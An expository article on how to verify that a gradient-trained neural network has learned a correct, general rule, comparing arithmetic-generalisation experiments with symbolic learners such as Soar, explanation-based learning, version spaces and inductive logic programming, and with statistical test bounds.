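# Verifying that a neural network trained by gradient descent has learned a correct and general rule

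## What does it mean for a learned rule to be correct and general?

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, its weights. Training, usually by some form of gradient descent, starts from arbitrary weights and changes them a little at a time until the network's outputs fit a set of examples. Verifying the rule the network has learned means establishing, by proof or by test, that it agrees with some standard on a specified set of inputs.

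In 1949 Alan Turing proved that a short program computes the factorial function by proving a small fact about each instruction and joining the facts together. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) describes proofs about networks as following the same style. But Turing could read the program he was working on, and he knew what each line was for. Symbolic learners, which learn an explicit rule, a logic program or an automaton, also produce something a person can read in this way. Gradient descent produces weights, which a person can't read like that.

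If a network is trained only on sums of numbers with at most three digits, correct answers on those sums don't show whether it has learned addition or another rule that agrees with addition on small numbers. *Exact Learning of Arithmetic with Differentiable Agents* (Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion, 2025) describes an experiment close to this case. The researchers trained a network of 8,900 weights, which reads and writes one cell of a grid at a time, on 225 decimal sums of this size, with every step of the working included. They then tested it on numbers of up to 2,450 digits, where the hardware ran out of memory, and found no errors. At each length they tested ten random pairs and the hundred pairs in which each number repeats a single digit, which they had found to be the hard cases, but there are about 10^4900 possible pairs of 2,450-digit numbers.

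A training set can fit many different rules. For example, infinitely many rules agree with addition on all three-digit numbers. Saul Kripke raised the same problem about people in his work on rule-following. He invented an operation, "quus", that agrees with "plus" when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. If someone has only ever added numbers below 57, their answers fit both operations equally well. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (Barman, Naim and Asher, 2026) applies Kripke's work to language models.

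In practice, networks often end up with one of the other rules. Barman and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model, on sums of numbers with up to 15 digits. It got 94.44% of sums right within that range, 0.10% at 16 and 17 digits, and none at 18 and 19. Changing how a network encodes digit positions can move the drop to longer numbers. With one such change, Qwen3-0.6B, trained on up to 20 digits, still got 34.20% right at 23 and 24 digits, where the unmodified version got none right. The researchers acknowledge that longer numbers test both the ability to represent a long numeral and the ability to carry out the procedure on it, and that their experiments don't fully separate the two. So we can't tell from a collapse which rule the network had learned. Kripke's argument applies just as well to the network that passed every test up to 2,450 digits.

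### What training leaves behind

Albarghouthi describes a network as a graph of simple operations. Each node multiplies its inputs by weights, adds a constant (also a weight) and passes on the total, usually after applying an activation function such as max(0, x), which replaces negative values with zero. One of the smallest examples computes max(0, 2x + 1), with weights 2 and 1. Large networks chain together billions of these operations.

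A transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, takes in a sequence of tokens (digits, symbols or pieces of words) and outputs the next one, which is then added to the input. Its attention layers bring information from earlier positions to the current one, and its feed-forward layers do further computation at each position separately. Dimitris Papailiopoulos maintains a public challenge to build the smallest transformer that adds ten-digit numbers. He explains that attention lines up the matching digits, the feed-forward layers compute each digit sum and its carry, and generating the answer one digit at a time moves the carry along. The smallest entry set by hand has 10 weights, and the smallest trained entry has 62. A hand-set entry shows that the architecture can represent ten-digit addition, but not that training would find those weights.

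Training proceeds by gradient updates. The loss is a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones on a batch of examples, and the gradient of the loss gives, for each weight, how fast the loss rises as that weight rises. An update moves every weight a small step the other way:

new weights = old weights − step size × gradient of the loss

Suppose the example for the tiny network above is that input 1 should give 4, but the network gives 3. With half the squared error as the loss, the gradient is −1 for both weights, so a step size of 0.1 changes them to 2.1 and 1.1, and the output rises to 3.2. Papazov and colleagues trained their adder for 500,000 rounds with a refined version of this step.

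The two new numbers determine the network's output exactly for every possible input. But the update doesn't describe the rule in terms anyone would use for the task, or record which example changed the weights or why 4 was the right answer. It also doesn't specify the range of inputs where the rule holds. The network will produce an output for input 1,000 just as it does for input 1, even though no example was close to 1,000.

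### Correct, over-general, over-specific

Symbolic learning has a settled vocabulary for correctness and generality. The most useful definitions here come from *Procedural Knowledge Learning*, part of the manual for Soar, an architecture whose agents run on if-then rules. A Soar agent works through a subproblem in steps, then stores a single new rule that summarises the working. The rule is correct if it produces exactly the results that the original working would have produced. In principle, one can check this by blocking the rule, letting the agent reason through the problem again, and comparing the results. A rule's generality is the range of situations to which it can apply, and Soar is designed to learn the most general rule that is still correct.

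A rule is over-general if it applies in situations where the original reasoning would never have taken place. Every over-general rule is therefore incorrect, since it gives a result where the reasoning would have given none. But a rule can be incorrect without being over-general if it applies in the right situation and does the wrong thing there. The manual describes a case in which several facts about a situation all lead to one intermediate conclusion, from which the agent draws one result. The learned rule skips the intermediate step and matches each fact separately, so it produces several results instead of one.

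An over-specific rule fails to apply in some cases where the standard would have supported its result. An older version of Soar learned a subtraction rule that fired only for a column with 0 above 7 and particular digits in the neighbouring columns. The agent learned 1,263 such rules, while a later version needed 8. These narrow rules can be entirely correct, but when none of them matches, the agent goes back to working the problem out.

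A plain network has no conditions that can fail to match an input, so it gives an answer even where its rule doesn't apply. *Too Big to Think* (2025) reports on a small transformer that solved unseen single-digit sums such as 5 + 7 perfectly, but scored 0% on sums with numbers up to 19, excluding the single-digit ones. Its rule could be called over-specific, because it works only for numbers up to 9, or over-general, because the network kept producing answers beyond that range and they were wrong. Which description fits depends on where the rule is supposed to stop applying, and someone has to supply that boundary from outside the network.

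Soar's definition of correctness is also limited because its standard is the learner's own reasoning. If the programmer's subtraction rules borrow wrongly, a learned rule that reproduces the wrong borrow is correct by this definition. The same would be true of a network that perfectly copied a faulty teacher's worked steps. Under a wider definition, a rule is correct if it agrees with a stated standard on the inputs where the rule applies. That standard may be a specification, a reference program or the reasoning that the rule summarises.

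### What a guarantee has to fix

Any guarantee about a learned rule must specify what counts as correct, which inputs it covers and how strong the claim is. The inputs may be one small region (every image close to a given photograph), a distribution (pairs of ten-digit numbers drawn at random), all inputs up to some length, or inputs of every length. The claim may rest on a proof, a bound that holds with a stated probability, or an estimate from tests.

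Papailiopoulos's challenge is a good example of an explicit standard, although a very low one. A model must add two integers, each from 0 to 9,999,999,999, and it passes if it gets at least 99% of 10,000 random pairs right, which only estimates its accuracy over the full range. *Represented Is Not Computed* (2026) is similarly careful about a transformer that extracts digits of numbers written in different bases. The transformer was 99.83% accurate on combinations of number and base that were absent from training, but all of the numbers were below 1,000, and the paper explicitly makes no inference that the rule holds for arbitrarily large numbers.

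A rule can be right on 99.9% of a distribution without being right on every input. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, found that two language models, Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B, add three-digit numbers roughly as if they chose the first digit of the answer after checking only the next column for a carry. This works unless the middle digits sum to 9, as in 147 + 255, where the carry depends on the last column and the shortcut is right only half the time. The paper predicts 97.4% accuracy on the first digit by treating the 19 possible middle sums as equally likely, but 10 of the 100 digit pairs sum to 9, so the shortcut would score 95% on random digits. Without a worked example in the prompt, Gemma scored 97.12% and Mistral 94.60%, so the fit is looser than the paper suggests. The shortcut's accuracy also depends on the test distribution, and would fall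 to 50% on a test made up only of sums whose middle digits add to 9.

Better training can make a network's errors rarer without making its rule correct. Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*, start from an earlier one-layer transformer that was 99% accurate but answered 555 + 446 with 0901, because it lost a carry that had to pass through several columns. They added many such cases to the training data, and 29 of their 46 later models made fewer than ten errors in a million test questions. There are ten billion five-digit addition problems, so an error rate of ten in a million would still mean 100,000 wrong answers. A ten-digit adder that failed only when a carry ran from the last column to the first would err on about one random pair in two billion. An ordinary random test would miss this fault, even though it affects some 45 billion pairs.

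A small error rate matters more on longer inputs. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) tested leading language models of 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and all of them added poorly as the numbers grew longer. Many mistakes came at close carries, columns where the digits sum to 9 or 10, and these mistakes fit a model in which each close carry goes wrong independently with probability p. A problem with n close carries then comes out right with probability (1 − p)^n, so the rule is correct at every length only if p = 0. If p were 0.1%, for example, accuracy would be 99.9% on problems with one close carry and about 37% on problems with a thousand.

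### Specifications and verifiers

A claim about all lengths can be verified with finitely many checks, because a finite rule can cover infinitely many inputs. A finite automaton is a machine with finitely many states that reads a string symbol by symbol and accepts or rejects it. Three states are enough to check a written sum of any length. The machine reads the columns from the right, and its state is "no carry", "carry" or "mistake found". If it ends in "no carry", the sum is right. Checking what the machine does in each state, for each possible column, is enough to verify it for numbers of any length, including those with a million digits.

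Proving something about a network also requires a specification, a precise statement of what the output must satisfy for each input in a given set. Albarghouthi writes specifications as a precondition on the input, a run of the program, and a postcondition on the output. For example, a specification for a program that computes x + 1 could be that if x ≤ 0.1, then x + 1 ≤ 1. This property is false, and 0.1 is a counterexample because it gives 1.1.

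A complete specification of sorting is that, given any list of numbers, the output must contain the same numbers, each as many times as before, in non-decreasing order. No one can write an equivalent specification for recognising cats, because the standard is human judgement, which we can sample by collecting labels but cannot define over every grid of pixels. Albarghouthi points out that people use deep learning for such tasks precisely because they can't define them mathematically. We can specify only part of what we want from the network. A typical property is that it must give an image the same label as a given photograph if no pixel differs by more than 0.1 between the two. Such properties are worth proving, but they fall well short of correctness, since a network that labels every image "dog" satisfies this one for every photograph.

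A verifier is a program that tries to determine whether a network satisfies a specified property. It is sound if it never reports a false property as proved. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a verifier that always returns "unknown" is sound. A verifier is complete if, given enough time, it settles every property in the class it handles. In Albarghouthi's account, the methods called complete verification turn the network and the property into a system of constraints and solve it, while approximate methods pass whole sets of inputs through the network at once.

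Papazov and colleagues relied on random tests because their networks, which read and write on an unbounded grid, can imitate any computer program, and no general procedure can decide whether two arbitrary programs compute the same thing. This rules out a complete verifier for all networks of their kind, but it does not rule out a proof that one particular network, with its 8,900 weights, adds correctly at every length.

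## What do symbolic learners guarantee about their rules, and on what conditions?

Symbolic learners can offer stronger guarantees than random tests, but those guarantees are only as good as what the learner starts with. Some learners start with a theory of their subject and prove that a new rule follows from it. Others start with examples and a limited language of rules, and keep only the rules that fit the examples.

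### Proving a rule from a single example

Explanation-based learning uses a theory to work out why one example has some property, then turns that explanation into a general rule. Mitchell, Keller and Kedar-Cabelli (1986), in *Explanation-Based Generalization*, gave a version of the method that doesn't depend on the subject. It needs four inputs:

- a definition of the property, which they call the goal concept
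- one example that has the property
- a domain theory, which is a set of rules and facts about the subject
- a statement of which terms the learned rule may use

Without the last input, the program could simply return the definition and learn nothing.

Their main example is about when it is safe to stack one object on another. By definition, x is safe to stack on y if y isn't fragile or if x is lighter than y. The program can't apply this definition directly, because the descriptions it receives list properties like volume, density, colour and owner. The training example is a red box, with volume 1 and density 0.1, on a blue end table. According to the domain theory, an object's weight is its volume times its density, and an end table weighs 5 by default.

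The program first proves that the example is safe. The box weighs 1 × 0.1 = 0.1 and the table weighs 5, so the box is lighter and the definition holds. The proof doesn't use colours or owners, so the program drops them.

Next, the program works backwards through the proof to find what each step needs in general. Safety needs x to be lighter than y. That needs two weights, with the first below the second. The first weight comes from a volume and a density, and the second comes from y being an end table. Put together, these conditions give the learned rule:

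if x has volume v and density d, v × d < 5, and y is an end table, then x is safe to stack on y

Some earlier programs generalised only by replacing the constants in an explanation with variables. Doing that here, without a condition relating the box's volume and density, would produce a rule that applies to a box of any weight. The program gets the limit v × d < 5 from the proof, so it doesn't have to search through the other relations between the two objects to find it.

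A proof can supply a condition that the example alone would not suggest. LEX, a program that learned when to use different steps of integration, can solve ∫7x² dx by moving the 7 outside the integral and then applying the power rule, which turns x^r into x^(r+1)/(r+1). The power rule doesn't work when r = −1, because it would divide by zero. Tracing this restriction back through the solution gives the general rule that moving the constant outside is useful for integrals of the form ∫a·x^r dx where r is not −1.

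Whenever such a rule applies, the domain theory proves its conclusion. But the rule usually won't cover every case where the conclusion is true. The stacking rule doesn't apply to a heavy box on a sturdy shelf, although the definition allows it, because the proof used the part of the definition about weight, not the part about fragility. The calculus rule leaves out ∫7/x dx, where moving the 7 outside the integral also helps but the next step is different. Judged against the full definition, both rules are over-specific in the previous section's sense.

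The proof also depends on the theory being true. If a particular end table weighs only 2, the learned rule would still classify stacking a box of weight 4 on it as safe, because the theory assumes that end tables weigh 5. The theory contradicts itself here, since the table's weight can also be calculated from its volume and density. Mitchell and colleagues call this the inconsistent theory problem. They also describe theories that are incomplete, such as economic theories that can't prove why a certain stock doubled in a year, and theories that are complete but intractable, such as the rules of chess, which determine whether each opening move is good but can't be used in practice to prove it.

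Explanation-based learning therefore teaches a program only what its theory already implies. This can still be very useful, as the chess example suggests, because a program can contain all the rules of a game but none of the strategy. But people mostly train neural networks on tasks for which no such theory exists, such as recognising cats.

### How Soar turns its working into a rule

Soar's learning mechanism, chunking, developed independently of this work. *Mapping Explanation-Based Generalization onto Soar* (Rosenbloom and Laird, 1986) describes chunking as "similar to but not the same as" explanation-based generalisation, and shows how parts of one correspond to parts of the other. The main practical difference is that a Soar agent doesn't need a person to choose a goal concept and an example, because each subproblem it solves provides both. The agent's own if-then rules serve as the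 domain theory.

In Soar, an agent performs a task by applying a series of operators, each of which changes a state that represents the current situation. When the agent's rules don't determine what to do next, Soar creates a substate, a separate workspace for the subproblem, and the original state becomes the superstate. Rules then fire in the substate until one of them adds a fact, called a result, to the superstate. Soar immediately builds a new rule for that result.

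Soar prepares for this before there is any result. Each time a rule fires in the substate, Soar records the facts that the rule matched and the rule's logic: which parts were variables, which were constants, and what limits the rule placed on their values. The full record is called the behaviour trace. Version 9.4 recorded only the facts. If a rule had matched a 7, for example, the record didn't show whether the rule required a 7 or would have matched any digit.

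Once there is a result, Soar finds the rule firing that produced it and looks up the source of every fact that firing used. If a fact was already in the superstate, it becomes a condition of the new rule. If another rule created the fact inside the substate, Soar traces that rule's firing in the same way. The new rule omits anything that didn't contribute to the result. In one example from Soar's manual, an agent that moves blocks with a gripper condenses five rule firings into one rule with 14 conditions and two actions.

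Soar then uses identities, which are groups of variables that must refer to the same thing, to determine which constants should become variables. Two variables share an identity if they have the same name in one rule firing, or if an action in one rule creates a fact and a condition in another rule tests the matching part of that fact. Two facts don't share an identity just because they contain the same number. If either side of a link between an action and a condition requires a specific value, the new rule keeps that value as a constant. The remaining identities become variables.

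Soar must also preserve limits on values during this process. If a rule in the substate requires x to be less than 7, Soar attaches the limit to the identity of x, so that it still applies where x has a different name. The substate often tests intermediate facts that won't appear in the new rule, and attaching the limit to the identity lets Soar move it to a condition that will.

To form the rule, Soar copies the superstate facts as conditions, adds the limits and replaces values with variables where the identities allow. It also merges conditions that could only match the same fact, removes redundant tests and reorders the remaining conditions to make matching fast.

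Soar requires every object in a rule's conditions to be connected to a state in the rule. Occasionally an object isn't, and Soar repairs the rule by searching its current memory for the shortest chain of facts that connects the object to a state, then adding that chain to the conditions. The original reasoning never used those facts, so the repaired rule can be too specific.

### Eight subtraction rules instead of 1,263

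The narrow subtraction rule in the manual fits a problem such as 500 − 137. In the ones column, the agent has to subtract 7 from 0. It can't borrow from the tens column, which also has a 0 on top, so it borrows from the 5. The 5 becomes 4, the 0 next to it becomes 9, and the ones column becomes 10 − 7 = 3. The rule Soar 9.4 learned contains all of these digits, so it doesn't fit 802 − 346, where the agent has to follow the same steps.

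Soar 9.6 learned a rule that covers both. These are its main conditions:

| Condition in the general rule | In 500 − 137 | What it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| The top digit in this column is smaller than the bottom digit | 0 is smaller than 7 | Columns that need no borrow, such as 8 above 3 |
| No earlier borrow has changed this column's top digit | The 0 is still 0 | Columns whose original top digit is out of date |
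| The next column's top digit is less than 1, and borrowing has already given it a new value | 0 has become 9 | Numbers such as 540, where the next column can lend directly |
| The top digit in the column after that is at least 1, and lending has already reduced it | 5 has become 4 | Numbers such as 5,000, where the borrow must travel further |

The two zeros in 500 show why identities are useful. A program that records only values can't determine whether the rule requires the two digits to be equal. In the behaviour trace, the agent compared one zero with the 7 below it and the other with 1, and nothing in the reasoning connected the two zeros, so the general rule gives them separate variables. The 7 in the column and the 7 in the subtraction fact 10 − 7 = 3 do share an identity, so the rule uses one variable for both. Without that link, the agent could look up the answer to a different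 subtraction.

The first two conditions in the table determine whether adding ten and subtracting gives the right digit for this column. The other two require the borrow to follow the same route as in the original working. Without them, the agent could write the correct digit here but leave the neighbouring columns unchanged, which would make the final answer wrong.

The general rule covers 45 pairs of digits in the current column, since the top digit must be smaller than the bottom one. The lending column can contain any digit from 1 to 9, which makes 45 × 9 = 405 combinations. The old rule covered one of them. Someone could check all 405 by hand, and because the rule depends on only three columns, the check would apply to numbers of any length. It would show that this one rule writes the right digit, provided the agent's stored table of subtraction facts is correct. A proof that the agent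 subtracts correctly would also have to cover the other rules and the order in which they fire.

Soar can't always learn rules this general. Suppose one rule in the substate adds two numbers, and another accepts the total only if it is less than 5. Soar can't write "the sum of these two numbers is less than 5" as a condition, so the new rule is correct but applies only to the exact values those two numbers had. The stacking rule needed a similar condition, v × d < 5, and could include it because its language allowed calculations in conditions. How general a correct rule can be depends partly on what the rule language can express.

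### How a learned rule can still be wrong

Chunking sometimes produces incorrect rules, and Soar's manual has a fairly long list of the known ways this can happen. In most of them, something affects the agent's reasoning, but the learned rule has no condition that tests for it.

One example is the knowledge that an agent uses to choose between operators. Soar's designers originally assumed that this knowledge would affect only how quickly an agent found a result, so chunking left it out of the learned rules. But an agent can mark an operator as "worst", meaning that it should be used only when no other options remain. A result from that operator may be right only because the other options failed. The learned rule doesn't include this condition, so it can fire before those options have been tried.

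Soar has a setting that traces back through these choices as well, which makes the learned rules more specific. According to the manual, it is off by default because it slows the agent down and many agents don't need it. On the reference page for Soar's *chunk* command, the summary table shows the setting as on, but the text describes it as off.

If a Soar agent picks an operator at random, solving the same subproblem again could produce a different result, and no fixed rule can match that behaviour. According to the manual, Soar detects these cases and doesn't add the rule. But the command reference lists the filter for them as "not yet enabled" and random choice as a situation Soar currently allows. Anyone relying on this protection would need to test whether their version has it.

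Tests for absent facts can also make rules over-general. For example, an agent might conclude that a path is clear because its substate contains no record of an obstacle. To build a correct rule from this, Soar would have to work out every situation in which that record would be missing, which isn't practical. It leaves the test out instead, so the learned rule may treat a path as clear when it isn't. This problem doesn't arise if the missing fact would have been in the superstate, because the rule can then test for its absence directly, as the subtraction rule does when it checks that no earlier borrow has changed the top digit.

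A similar problem occurs when an agent waits until it has tried every operator and then bases a result on being stuck. Being stuck isn't a fact about the superstate, so the new rule would have no conditions, and Soar rejects it. The result remains, however, and a later rule that depends on it can be over-general. The manual's current fix, which it calls "a bit of a hack", is for the programmer to add a special test that prevents Soar from learning from this reasoning.

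When several facts lead to the same intermediate conclusion, the rule Soar learns can fire once for each fact and produce too many results. Soar can't currently learn a single condition that accepts any of the facts, which would be the ideal solution. A programmer can avoid the error by storing the intermediate conclusion in the superstate, where the learned rule can match it once.

Soar agents can also retrieve facts from long-term memory, and this can make a learned rule wrong. The stored fact may change later. The agent may have retrieved it only because it was the most active memory at the time, a reason the behaviour trace doesn't record. And if the fact goes directly into the substate, Soar treats it as part of the substate's own reasoning, so the learned rule doesn't require the fact to be present.

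Some programmers take advantage of this last effect. An agent that learns a task from instructions shouldn't need to hear them again every time, so it helps if the rule leaves out the instructions. The programmer then has to make sure that other conditions still restrict where the rule applies.

Soar addresses these problems with correctness filters, which block a rule from being formed if its behaviour trace contains a known source of error. In version 9.6.0, only the filter for absent facts works. By default, Soar allows the rules this filter would block, because in some agents tests for absent facts are harmless and so common that the filter would stop the agent learning anything. The command reference also lists filters for omitted selection knowledge, random choices, conflated alternatives and memory retrieval, but none of them is enabled.

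A programmer can still use the behaviour trace to look for problems. For each rule, Soar can report whether the reasoning that produced it tested for an absent fact in the substate and whether the rule needed repair. These reports narrow down which rules to check, though they don't prove that a rule is wrong.

The developers think it is theoretically possible to detect nearly all the sources of error they have identified. Doing so wouldn't prove that every remaining rule is correct, because they compiled the list while developing the system and may have missed some sources.

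### Keeping every rule that fits the examples

Without a domain theory, a learner has to generalise from examples and needs some other reason to prefer one rule over another. The version space method, which Tom Mitchell introduced in the 1970s, limits the learner to a fixed language of rules and keeps track of every rule in it that fits the examples so far. Mitchell and colleagues describe it as storing two sets, the most specific and the most general of the rules that fit. Every other rule that fits lies between these sets, so the method doesn't have to list them all.

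Suppose the rule has the form "x is at least t", where x and t are whole numbers from 0 to 10. This gives 11 possible rules. A negative example at 3 shows that the correct rule rejects 3, so t must be at least 4. A positive example at 6 shows that it accepts 6, so t can be at most 6. This leaves t = 4, 5 or 6. The most general remaining rule is "x is at least 4", and the most specific is "x is at least 6".

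Even at this point, the learner can guarantee most of its answers. All three rules reject the numbers from 0 to 3 and accept the numbers from 6 to 10, so its answers for those nine numbers are right whichever rule is correct. The rules differ only on 4 and 5, for which a cautious learner could return "unknown", much as a sound verifier does when it fails to prove a property.

If the learner can ask for labels, it can find t with at most two queries, starting with 5. If 5 is negative, t must be 6. If 5 is positive, t is 4 or 5, and a query at 4 decides between them. Each well-chosen query can roughly halve the number of remaining rules, so this works on much larger ranges too. If x and t could be any whole number from 0 to a million, 20 queries would always be enough to find t.

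If t is 5, a negative example at 4 and a positive one at 5 are enough to prove it, whether the range goes up to ten or a million. By contrast, the neural network learned addition from 225 worked sums, and testing it on very long numbers still couldn't prove it correct. Someone chose the symbolic learner's language before seeing any data, and that language contains so few rules that two examples are enough, even though they are no more informative than the sums.

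Mitchell and colleagues suggest combining examples and explanations by first explaining each training example, then giving the resulting general rules to the version space method. This should need fewer examples, but the final step still depends on the language and is not justified by the theory.

They also describe a program called UNIMEM that works in the opposite order. It first looks for patterns in congressional voting records, such as midwestern members supporting farm subsidies, and then tries to explain the patterns using a domain theory. This is closer to what we'd have to do with a neural network, where training produces the rule first and any justification must come afterwards.

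Rosenbloom and Aasman (1990), in *Knowledge Level and Inductive Uses of Chunking (EBL)*, used Soar's chunking for version-space learning. The agent's domain theory contained statements that the agent didn't assume were true, and examples could increase its belief in them. So chunking can also learn rules that don't follow from settled knowledge. Such a rule still has a recorded derivation, but the derivation is only as reliable as the uncertain statements in it.

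### Learning logic programs

Inductive logic programming (ILP) learns more complex rules than a threshold on a number. Its rules contain variables and relations, and can refer to themselves. The learner starts with positive examples, negative examples and background knowledge, and searches for a set of rules called a hypothesis.

A hypothesis is complete if, together with the background knowledge, it implies every positive example. It is consistent if it implies none of the negative ones. (This is a different meaning of "complete" from the one used for verifiers.)

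The statement add(2, 0, 2) means that 2 + 0 = 2. Suppose the positive examples are add(2, 0, 2) and add(5, 0, 5), and the only negative example is add(2, 0, 3). The hypothesis add(X, 0, X), which means that adding zero to any number gives that number, is complete and consistent. But so is a hypothesis that just lists the two positive examples. Both properties depend only on how a hypothesis fits the given examples, so they don't show whether it will work on anything else.

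ILP systems compare hypotheses by generality, usually through subsumption. One rule subsumes another if some substitution for its variables turns every part of it into a part of the other rule. For example, add(X, Y, Z) subsumes add(X, 0, Z), because we can substitute 0 for Y, and add(X, 0, Z) subsumes add(X, 0, X), because we can substitute X for Z. Adding a condition to an if-then rule also makes it more specific, because the longer rule contains every part of the shorter one.

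This ordering lets a learner reject many hypotheses at once. The rule add(X, 0, Z) implies the negative example add(2, 0, 3). Every more general rule also implies it, so the learner can discard them all without testing them. If a hypothesis fails to imply a positive example, every more specific hypothesis will fail to imply it too.

Gordon Plotkin showed how to find the least general generalisation of two examples, a rule that covers both and is at least as specific as any other rule that does. For simple statements such as add(2, 0, 2) and add(5, 0, 5), the method compares the two examples position by position. It keeps the value where they agree and uses a variable where they differ, reusing the same variable if the same pair of values appears again. These two examples give add(X, 0, X).

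Cautious rules can still be misleading. The examples add(2, 2, 4) and add(3, 3, 6) give add(X, X, Y), because both happen to add a number to itself. This rule is too specific, since it doesn't apply to 2 + 3, and too general, since it implies that 2 + 2 = 5. A negative example would reveal the second problem. Soar would avoid the first if the agent had worked with the two numbers separately, because it generalizes from how the agent's reasoning used them, while Plotkin's method uses only their values.

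Popper, an ILP system introduced by Andrew Cropper and Rolf Morel, generates a hypothesis, tests it on the examples, and uses any failure to rule out others. It excludes generalisations of a hypothesis that implies a negative example, and specialisations of one that misses a positive example. It tries shorter hypotheses first, so if its language contains a complete and consistent hypothesis, the first one it finds will be as short as possible, which Cropper and Morel call an optimal solution.

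"Optimal" here means shortest, counting the conditions and conclusions in the program, not most likely to be correct. If the examples only include sums of numbers below 57, then both addition and Kripke's "quus" are complete and consistent. In an ordinary arithmetical language, addition is shorter, because quus needs an extra test for numbers of 57 or above. But if the language had quus built in and addition had to be defined from it, the shorter program might be wrong. So the guarantee depends on the choice of language, as it did for version spaces.

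If the language is suitable, the program an ILP system learns can be much easier to verify than a neural network. Addition of natural numbers, for example, needs only two rules: X + 0 = X, and if X + Y = Z, then X + (Y + 1) = Z + 1. These are short enough for a person to prove by induction that they give the right answer for every pair of numbers, because the first rule covers zero and the second covers each step up from there. The ILP system wouldn't supply this proof, since it only checks the examples.

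### When the language or the data is wrong

A learner can return a wrong rule if the correct one isn't in its language. In the earlier example with the whole numbers from 0 to 10, if the correct rule were "x is even", the first two examples would still be a negative at 3 and a positive at 6, leaving t = 4, 5 or 6. The learner would query 5, get a negative, and return "x is at least 6". This is the only rule in the language that fits all three examples, but it is wrong about 0, 2, 4, 7 and 9, five of the 11 numbers.

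More examples might expose the mistake. If the learner queried 7, the label would be negative, which fits no remaining rule, so the version space would become empty. An empty version space shows that either the language or the data is wrong, but not which. However, the learner's query method doesn't favor 7, because all the remaining rules give the same answer there. The method assumes that the correct rule is in the language, so it isn't designed to test that assumption.

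Incorrect labels have much the same effect. If the correct rule is "x is at least 4" but 5 is mislabelled as negative, the learner will settle on t = 6 without detecting a contradiction. In ILP, one example wrongly labelled negative can eliminate the correct hypothesis and everything more general than it. Researchers have extended Popper to handle noisy data by allowing some errors and balancing them against program length, so the best program may not fit every example.

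Explanation-based learning is less exposed to these problems, because the rule comes from the domain theory and the example mainly determines which proof to use. But the theory has to be true, since a false theory can produce a false rule from an accurate example. Soar requires less, because its learned rules are only meant to reproduce what the agent's own rules would have done, but its guarantee is also weaker.

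### What could carry over to neural networks

None of these methods works directly on the weights of an ordinary neural network. Gradient descent doesn't search a short list of readable rules, and a large network can represent so many functions that a few examples could never narrow them down to one. However, some parts of the symbolic methods don't depend on how the rule was learned, and researchers could try to recreate those parts for networks.

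The most useful thing a symbolic learner provides is an explicit rule. We can check the subtraction rule or the two rules for addition because we can read them and break them into cases. There are two obvious ways to get something similar from a network. We can design the network so that its weights correspond to readable rules, as in differentiable logic programming, which uses gradient descent to choose between logical clauses. Or we can train an ordinary network and extract a rule afterwards, but then we also have to prove that the network follows the rule, because a correct rule doesn't help much otherwise.

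A recorded justification would be harder to recreate for a neural network. Soar can explain a learned rule because each step in the behaviour trace is a rule with stated conditions. A record of every gradient update would show how the weights changed, but not why the resulting behaviour was correct or what limits it should have. A justification for a trained network would probably have to be built after training, from what the network computes. Most of Soar's known errors come from omissions in its explanations, which suggests that this justification should also list anything it leaves out.

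A generality ordering would let us compare rules without testing them on every input. With subsumption, one counterexample can eliminate a whole family of hypotheses. We have no practical way to tell from the weights of two arbitrary large networks whether one accepts everything the other accepts. But a program can always decide this for finite automata, even when both accept infinitely many strings. So we could use the ordering after replacing a network with an automaton, if the replacement is accurate.

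We can check every case when a rule has few relevant cases, like the 405 cases of the subtraction rule. For a network, the hard part is proving that we have found the right cases. If a network adds numbers one column at a time, checking every combination of two digits and a carry would take only 200 tests. But those tests would show very little unless we could also prove that the network's answer never depends on anything else, such as the position of the column or the length of the number.

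Finally, learners can use queries and counterexamples. Networks are well suited to this because we can run them on any input and get an immediate answer. The L* algorithm learns a finite automaton by querying whether particular strings belong to a language, and then whether its proposed automaton is correct. If the automaton is wrong, the algorithm needs a string on which the automaton and the language disagree. Running a network settles the queries about particular strings, but it doesn't establish that an automaton matches the network on every string. Someone has to search for a counterexample, and finding none proves a match only if the search was exhaustive.

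## How much can held-out tests and statistical bounds establish?

The most common way to check a trained network is to run it on a held-out test, a set of examples that weren't in its training data. This doesn't require understanding the weights, so it works for networks of any size. The score can also support a guarantee whose strength is fairly easy to calculate.

### What a clean run shows

Suppose a network gets a fraction p of inputs wrong. It answers one random input correctly with probability 1 − p, and n independent inputs with probability (1 − p)^n. To find the largest error rate that could plausibly produce a clean run, we can set this probability to 5%:

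(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. If a network makes no errors in n tests, we can therefore say with 95% confidence that its error rate is below about 3/n. The 95% describes how reliable the method is, because a network with a higher error rate would pass all n tests less than 5% of the time.

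Papailiopoulos's challenge uses 10,000 random pairs of numbers with up to ten digits. A model that got all of them right would have an error rate below about 0.03%. But there are 10^20 possible pairs, so the model could still get about 3 × 10^16 of them wrong. To get that bound below one error, we'd need 3 × 10^20 random tests, which is more than testing every pair once.

The bound also holds only for the distribution that the tests came from. If the hypothetical adder from earlier fails only when a carry runs through all ten columns, a test of 10,000 random pairs has about a 1 in 220,000 chance of finding the fault. A 95% chance would require almost seven billion random pairs. Someone who suspected the fault could find it immediately by trying 9,999,999,999 + 1.

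It often helps to test the suspicious cases separately. If the adder passed 10,000 tests drawn only from the pairs with a full-length carry, its error rate on those pairs would be below about 0.03%. This result is much more informative than the same score on random pairs, but the tester has to know that long carries matter.

### The cost of choosing a network

The 3/n calculation assumes that we chose the network before seeing the test results. Suppose a team trains 1,000 networks, each with an error rate of 0.03%, and runs them all on 10,000 examples. About 50 will make no errors, just by luck. If the team picks one of these and reports its perfect score, 3/n will make the network look better than it is.

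The team can correct for this by dividing the 5% risk among the 1,000 networks, which leaves 0.005% for each. Setting (1 − p)^n to 0.005% gives p ≈ 9.9/n, so the limit rises from 0.03% to about 0.1%. The limit only about triples when the team chooses from a thousand times as many networks, because it grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates.

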